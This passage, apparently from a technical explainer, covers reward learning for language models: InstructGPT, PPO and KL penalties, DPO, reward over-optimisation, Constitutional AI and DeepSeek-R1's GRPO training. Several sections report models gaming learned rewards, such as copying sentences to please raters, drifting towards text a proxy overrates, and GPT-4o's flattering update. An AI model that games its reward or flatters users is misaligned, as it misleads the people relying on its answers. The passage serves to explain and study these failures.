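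The usual solution is to add a second requirement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, describes methods that look for rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never discovers what that reward is. But all these methods need someone to demonstrate the task, and a person can't easily show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip.

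Another approach lets people score the agent directly. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched an agent play *Tetris* and signaled approval or disapproval of its moves. By its third game the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that learned without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the method builds a model of the trainer's scores and always takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the trainer can already consider a move's long-term effects when judging it, and so handles most of the credit assignment.

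People may not use scores consistently. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same move gets less approval later. A comparison avoids part of this problem because the person judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could compare clips more consistently than score them.

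### What the scale assumes

Lambert and colleagues, writing mainly about language models, list the assumptions behind rewards that come from human preferences. These assumptions include that preferences exist, can be measured, and stay stable enough to train on, and that one model can represent the preferences of many people. The backflip hardly tested these assumptions, since one person judged one simple goal for less than an hour.

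The first assumption is open to dispute. Some behavioural economists hold that a "preference" may be only a convenient summary of habits, social norms, duties and legal limits. A reward model could still be useful on this view, because it only has to predict choices, but there would be less reason to expect people's choices between clips to match their choices in other circumstances. Lambert and colleagues also point out that the way options are displayed affects what people choose.

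The theoretical case for measuring preferences rests on the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet its four conditions, from completeness to continuity, then a utility function u exists such that the person prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when

E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

Any other function that works has the form au + b, where a is positive, so the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are fixed. Choices between gambles determine these relative sizes. For example, if someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, then B's utility is four fifths of the way from C's to A's.

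The people in the 2017 experiment compared clips, not gambles. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the gaps between scores from how often people disagree or change their minds, which can give very different results from gambles. Almost everyone would choose $100 over $99 every time, so the formula would put the two amounts far apart, even though the difference hardly matters to anyone. The theorem supports the idea that a person's goals can be measured on a numerical scale, but it doesn't guarantee that comparisons will recover that scale.

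Preferences can also change. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* describes a 1931 experiment in which Thurstone asked 240 children in Illinois to compare 13 kinds of bad behaviour and say which deserved more punishment. About a week later, the children watched a film about a gambler and made the comparisons again. The two sets of answers gave different scales. A similar effect can arise when training a reward model if people's standards shift while they judge hundreds of clips, because the loss treats every comparison as independent.

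Combining several people's preferences is even harder. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes a taste test of roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, and the table shows how often each diet won.

| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The first judge strongly disliked the pork from diet 1, and the second liked it best. The combined figures suggest mild differences between the diets, which matches neither judge's preferences. Bradley gives a test for such disagreements, but it requires a record of who made each judgement. Thurstone had warned that his method was safe for a group only if prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group.

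Groups can also have preferences that no scale fits. If one person ranks three clips A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three clips the same score, although nobody in the group thinks they are equally good. Lambert and colleagues connect this kind of difficulty with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet every reasonable condition of fairness.

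### How accurate the scale has to be

A defender of the method can reply that training doesn't need an accurate scale. Knox and Stone observed that their agent would behave exactly as the trainer wanted if its model ranked the available actions in the same order as the trainer did, whatever numbers it gave them. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do well without finding the true reward. And the 2017 agents learned useful behaviour using a formula that describes human choices only roughly.

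Knox and Stone's argument applies to an agent that considers only the next score. If an agent adds up rewards over time, the differences between rewards must also be about right. In the two-state world with a discount of 0.9, suppose a reward model correctly gave 0.5 for stopping in A but estimated the reward in B as 0.55 instead of 1. It would still rank B's reward above A's, but moving would be worth only 0.495, so the agent would stop when it should move. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting sums of rewards over clips, though clips of one or two seconds provide little information about trade-offs over longer periods.

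Training also changes which errors matter. A reward model may be accurate on behaviour people have judged but wrong about behaviour they have not yet seen, and an agent that maximises the predicted reward will tend to move towards any behaviour the model overrates. The endless rallies in *Pong* came from an error of this kind. A rough scale can therefore be good enough for training as long as people keep checking the behaviour it produces and can tell from what they see whether that behaviour is good.

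## InstructGPT: a learned reward applied to language

Two years after the backflip, three of the researchers behind it joined colleagues at OpenAI to try learned rewards on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text as input and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The first stage of its training, called pretraining, is supervised learning on a huge amount of text, with the token that came next in the text as the right answer.

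Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large Llama model from Meta that had only been pretrained. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model further, using a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

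### Tokens as actions

The agent is the language model, and its policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of a token, which is added to the text to form the next state. When the model produces an end token, the reward model scores the whole answer with a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training this way, with no reward for intermediate tokens and no discount.

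*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the same arrangement a bandit environment. The environment presents a random prompt, takes the complete answer as a single action, gives a reward and ends the episode. One answer has no effect on the next prompt, just as one patient's treatment has no effect on the next patient in Thompson's problem. Both descriptions are correct, but the bandit has far too many arms to try one by one. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations of 24 tokens. Training can work only because the model starts out favouring sensible text and because what it learns from one answer carries over to similar ones.

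In InstructGPT, the environment is little more than a stock of prompts and a reward model. Each step only adds a token to the text. No user replies, and the answer changes nothing in the world. When an agent balances a pole, physics determines when the pole falls, but here the reward comes almost entirely from a neural network, so the network's errors become part of the task.

### Smart copiers and a reversed sign

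In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The model continued passages from novels, and people chose the best of four continuations. Training used 5,000 of these choices. Raters then preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

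The method worked less well for summaries, where a model trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. As with the robot hand, the fault lay in the human judgements. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They also suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was quick.

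One training run went wrong in a different way, because a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary English. The model therefore stayed fluent while being trained toward the text that people would rate worst. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The result was much like Samuel's give-away checkers. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets workers stop a Toyota production line, so that any rater could halt a run.

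Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation and took more care in collecting human judgements. They gathered comparisons in large batches, trained the raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In the 2019 study, raters and researchers had picked the same best option out of four less than half the time. The new dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage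 points.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. It started from GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, and went through three stages:

1. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations by supervised learning.
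2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings, using the Bradley-Terry loss from the backflip experiment.
3. The model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked anything, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave its answers.

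Ranking saves a good deal of work because ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The rankings therefore supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. But comparisons from the same prompt are very similar. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It did much better when they kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

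About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, judged the models' outputs. OpenAI selected them with a test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted offensive text and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but to limit costs, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor.

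Human labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

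The comparison mainly measured how well the models followed instructions, which GPT-3 had never been trained to do, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more. The test prompts also came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although the results hardly changed with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Reinforcement learning produced only part of the improvement, because imitating the demonstrations already helped a lot. Raters still preferred the finished model to the largest one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time.

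Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned only the preferences of the contractors who produced its training data. Contractors who had produced none of that data preferred the model to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on four fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. The contractors who had produced no training data came through the same agencies as the others, so their agreement provides little evidence about the preferences of people in general.

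Contractors ranked the model's responses according to OpenAI's written instructions, and customers supplied most of the prompts. The instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests but helpfulness first during training, so InstructGPT tended to do what it was told. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when it was asked to be toxic. The researchers also told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspected that this was partly why the model, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it.

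### The policy gradient

The reward model scores an answer but doesn't show how to change the network's weights. The policy gradient provides the missing step. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the score. The expected score is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all answers. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of ln π, the gradient of the expected score is

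∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) ∇ln π(y | x)]

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, count this log-derivative trick among the field's foundational tools. It turns a sum over more answers than anyone could list into an average that can be estimated by sampling. The model generates some answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes each answer more likely in proportion to its score.

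Suppose the model gives a poor answer 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time. The poor answer earns a reward of 0 and the better one a reward of 1. A single weight controls the log-odds of the better answer. Sampling the better answer pushes the weight up by 1 × 0.8, and sampling the poor one leaves it unchanged. The average push is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Programs usually first subtract the expected reward, here 0.2, from the score to get a difference called the advantage. The better answer then gives a push of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the poor one gives −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04, so both pushes favor the better answer. The average push is still 0.16, but the pushes vary less and the model learns from every sample.

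InstructGPT estimated the expected reward with a second 6-billion-parameter network, a value function that began as a copy of the reward model. The value function predicted the final score from an unfinished answer and, like the pole balancer's critic, helped show which steps deserved credit or blame.

A large update based on a few hundred samples can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, limits how much the model gains from moving far in one go. Let w be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

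min[wA, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A]

where "clip" replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.60 increases this quantity, but going further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.40. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are the ones InstructGPT used. It wrote 512 answers at a time, made eight updates from them, and then wrote new ones, for 256,000 answers in all.

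### The price of moving away

PPO restrains each step but not the total distance, and over hundreds of rounds the model could end up anywhere. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here ρ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The KL penalty keeps some variety in the answers and keeps the model close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model trained to write cheerful fiction produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

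The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. For a given prompt, the expected reward after the charge is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))] = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

where

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the sum of ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales.

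Here the poor and better answers from earlier have reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 1, the poor answer keeps its weight of 0.8 and the better one gets 0.2 × e, or about 0.544. The better answer's probability rises to 0.544/1.344, or about 0.40. Always giving the better answer would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of ln 5, or about 1.61, which is worse than leaving the probabilities unchanged. If β is 0.1, the better answer's weight is 0.2 × e¹⁰, or about 4,405, and its probability rises to about 0.9998.

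A low β also makes the reward model's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 3 to a piece of gibberish that the reference model writes once in a billion answers. With β at 1, the gibberish remains extremely rare. With β at 0.1, its weight becomes 10⁻⁹ × e³⁰, or about 10,700, and the gibberish makes up 71% of the answers.

InstructGPT set β to 0.02, but the strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Even with this penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, and raising β never fully restored the scores on two of the reading tests. Mixing in more pretraining text worked better, though it didn't remove every loss.

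### Dropping the reward model

Nobody can calculate π* directly for a language model, since Z is a sum over every possible answer. PPO approaches it by trial and error. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which gets there by reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal which one, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. If people preferred answer y₁ to y₂, the loss is

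−ln σ(β ln[π(y₁ | x)/ρ(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x)/ρ(y₂ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the worked case with β at 1, the better answer went from 0.2 to 0.405 and the poor one from 0.8 to 0.595. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.705 and −0.295, and their difference is 1, exactly the gap between the rewards.

DPO needs no separate reward model, no value function and no sampling during training. It adjusts the language model on a fixed list of comparisons, as in supervised learning. In theory it aims at the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty, but the results can differ because a DPO model doesn't produce new answers for anyone to judge during training. The endless rallies in *Pong* showed what can happen when judgements come only from early behaviour. A perfectly consistent judge causes the same problem as in the backflip experiment, because the loss keeps falling as the probability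 of y₂ approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Other researchers soon proposed variants. *InstructionCP* (2024) mentions one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, that needs only a verdict of desirable or undesirable on a single answer.

### Too much of a good score

Stiennon and colleagues trained models against the same reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less even as the reward model scored them higher.

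Measuring this effect, known as over-optimisation, takes far more judgements than anyone would want to pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy and watched the gold score. They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

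best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

with different constants a and b for each method and each proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for illustration, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero, no better than the untrained model, when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

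The gold score must have fallen because the proxies made errors that optimisation exploits, like giving the gibberish a score of 3. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall.

Larger proxies and more data both delayed the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it did no more than stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their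 settings.

The gold model is itself only an imitation of human raters, so the experiment can't measure the errors it shares with its proxies. The curves also say nothing direct about how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up that question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

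√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The logarithm comes from a simple selection problem. The best of M random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the possible gain by only 41%. On this account, a developer should let the model move further from its reference only as the logarithm of the data grows.

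DPO has the same problem, because the language model itself serves as the reward model and makes similar errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The win rates followed the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

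### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

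According to the post, OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. The post doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

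Gao and colleagues measured a different failure, in which proxy reward models diverged from the judge they were meant to imitate. Here, even a reward model that perfectly predicted every click on the buttons could have favoured flattery, because people often like being agreed with. The contractors who judged InstructGPT had pages of instructions and no stake in the answer, whereas a user asking about their own business plan cares what the answer is and has no such guidance. The trial with users would not have revealed the problem if it measured success by the same kind of approval.

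### RLHF in 2026

Lambert now describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", though after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people treated it as nearly all that happens to a language model after pretraining. In his account, supervised learning on examples comes first and teaches the model the format of questions and answers. Preference training, by RLHF or a method such as DPO, shapes the style of the answers and adds a little ability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, then improves performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

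Lambert still considers preference training hard to do without. Supervised learning pushes a model towards particular tokens in each example, while RLHF compares whole answers and also trains the model to avoid some kinds. He reports that the effects of RLHF carry over better to new subjects. It costs more, however, and can make answers longer without making them better. His evidence comes mostly from published research and open models, and he notes that companies keep much of the leading work private, so the balance may differ within any one company.

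The division of labour follows from what a program can check. One of Lambert's examples is a person panicking about a presentation the next day. A curt reply and a warm one can both advise a quick rehearsal and a night's sleep, and no answer key shows which is better.

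## Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1: reward from models and programs

InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' rankings. Changing the standard would have required new rankings, and nobody could read hundreds of thousands of comparisons to find out what standard they reflected overall. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic instead wrote the standard down as 16 short principles and had a language model use them to judge which answers were more harmful.

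"Constitutional AI" also aimed to correct a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant. Contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often gave canned refusals and sometimes kept refusing for the rest of the conversation.

### Principles and self-revision

The first stage produced examples for supervised learning:

1. A model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
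2. A further prompt, based on a principle drawn at random, asked the model to say what was harmful about its answer.
3. Another prompt asked it to rewrite the answer. The program repeated the criticism and rewriting four times, with a fresh draw each time.
4. A pretrained model learned to imitate the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised their answers about as well without them, but the researchers kept the criticism step because it made the process easier to follow.

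In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included one of the principles. A typical principle was to choose the answer that was less harmful and that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

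The feedback model gives a probability for each option. If it gives the first answer a probability of 0.7, μ₁ in the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The gap between the scores could then grow very large, as it does with a perfectly consistent human judge. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the gap that minimises the loss below 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

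### What people still judged

The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People had also made the choices used to train the original helpful model and had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts. The researchers wrote the principles, in a way they admitted was fairly ad hoc. They therefore still set the reward for harmlessness, but through written instructions that another model interpreted.

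Crowdworkers then held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI-feedback models were also almost never evasive.

The comparison put human feedback at a slight disadvantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one. The people who supplied the earlier training data were not told this, so the reward model trained on their choices probably favoured evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from using a model as the judge.

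Too much training caused over-optimisation here too. Some models became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies, even when the user had asked a racist question. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The same correction with human labels would have required new comparisons.

### Rubrics

A constitution applies the same general principles to every prompt. A rubric can list what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns such a list into a reward by giving each criterion a weight. If the weights add up to 1, the reward is

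r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)

where each c is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. A rubric might give 0.5 for a safe dose of medicine, 0.3 for the signs that call for a doctor and 0.2 for plain language. An answer that gets the dose right in plain language but leaves out the warning signs earns 0.7. With a single criterion, that the answer matches a known solution, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

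Rubrics can also improve training on problems with known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

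The weights are a choice, like the can-collecting robot's penalty for a rescue, but a written rubric lets other people see and dispute them. A model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion, so a vague sentence about seeing a doctor may still earn the 0.3.

### The two checks behind R1-Zero

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can check a model's response. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such programs to train R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked examples.

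The reward had two parts with equal weight. An accuracy check compared the final answer with an answer key or, for programming problems, compiled the program and ran it on test cases. A format check confirmed that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, before its answer. Neither check examined the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs and retraining them would have required more computing resources.

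The language model is the agent, and its environment is a set of problems and the programs that check its answers. The people who wrote the answer keys and test cases and the engineers who chose the checks set the reward.

### Comparing answers within a group

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a value network about as large as the language model itself, and that network's predictions are hard to get right when a long answer may abandon its first approach halfway. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which has no value network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each reward with the others:

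Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If all four answers in a group pass the format check but only one is correct, their accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely, subject to PPO's limits on each update and a KL penalty.

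If three of the four answers are correct, each gets only 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success therefore has more influence than a routine one. Michie's later noughts-and-crosses program compared each result with the average of earlier games. GRPO instead uses the average of attempts at the same question, so good results on easy problems don't raise the standard for hard ones.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false step in a solution that ends with the right number becomes more likely, just as MENACE's blunder did in a game it went on to win.

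### What changed with training

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Before training, the model answered 15.6% of the questions correctly on average. The preprint of January 2025 reports 71.0% for the trained model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, reports 77.9%. R1-Zero's score on a test of graduate-level science questions also rose between the versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while several mathematics and coding scores stayed the same. Both versions report 86.7% on AIME when the model answers each question many times and its most common answer is scored.

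The answers grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. The reward did not specify any of these behaviors. The pretraining data contained much mathematics and code, and DeepSeek noted that some web pages in it included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model may therefore have seen such habits before reinforcement learning made them common.

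R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same pretrained model in four stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises these stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers when it responds to general requests.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
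|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with the two checks | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the checks and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with the checks and learned reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

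The checks mainly improved R1's mathematics, while the reward models mainly helped it give answers people would prefer. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps on tasks without a reliable check. R1's scores were close to the best available in early 2025, but later models have surpassed them.

### New ability or better odds?

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% could mean that training taught the model to solve new problems, or that it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Trained models beat the base models they started from when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or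 hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the methods that work on A replace the unusual approach that B needs. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

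Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

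They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already have from pretraining, whereas imitating a stronger model's written reasoning extends what a model can solve. Still, for someone who needs a single answer, a model that is right nine times in ten is far more useful than one that is right once in twenty, even if the ability came from pretraining.

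### Rewards from a coin toss

Experiments with random rewards also suggested that much of the ability was present before reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a study in which such rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains largely disappeared on a more recent test, AIME 2025.

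A coin toss carries no information about which answer is right, so the pushes it gives should cancel out on average. The review describes three competing explanations for the gains:

- PPO's limit on updates may favour habits the model already has. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 gains nothing from rising above 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The habit in question was solving problems by writing code.
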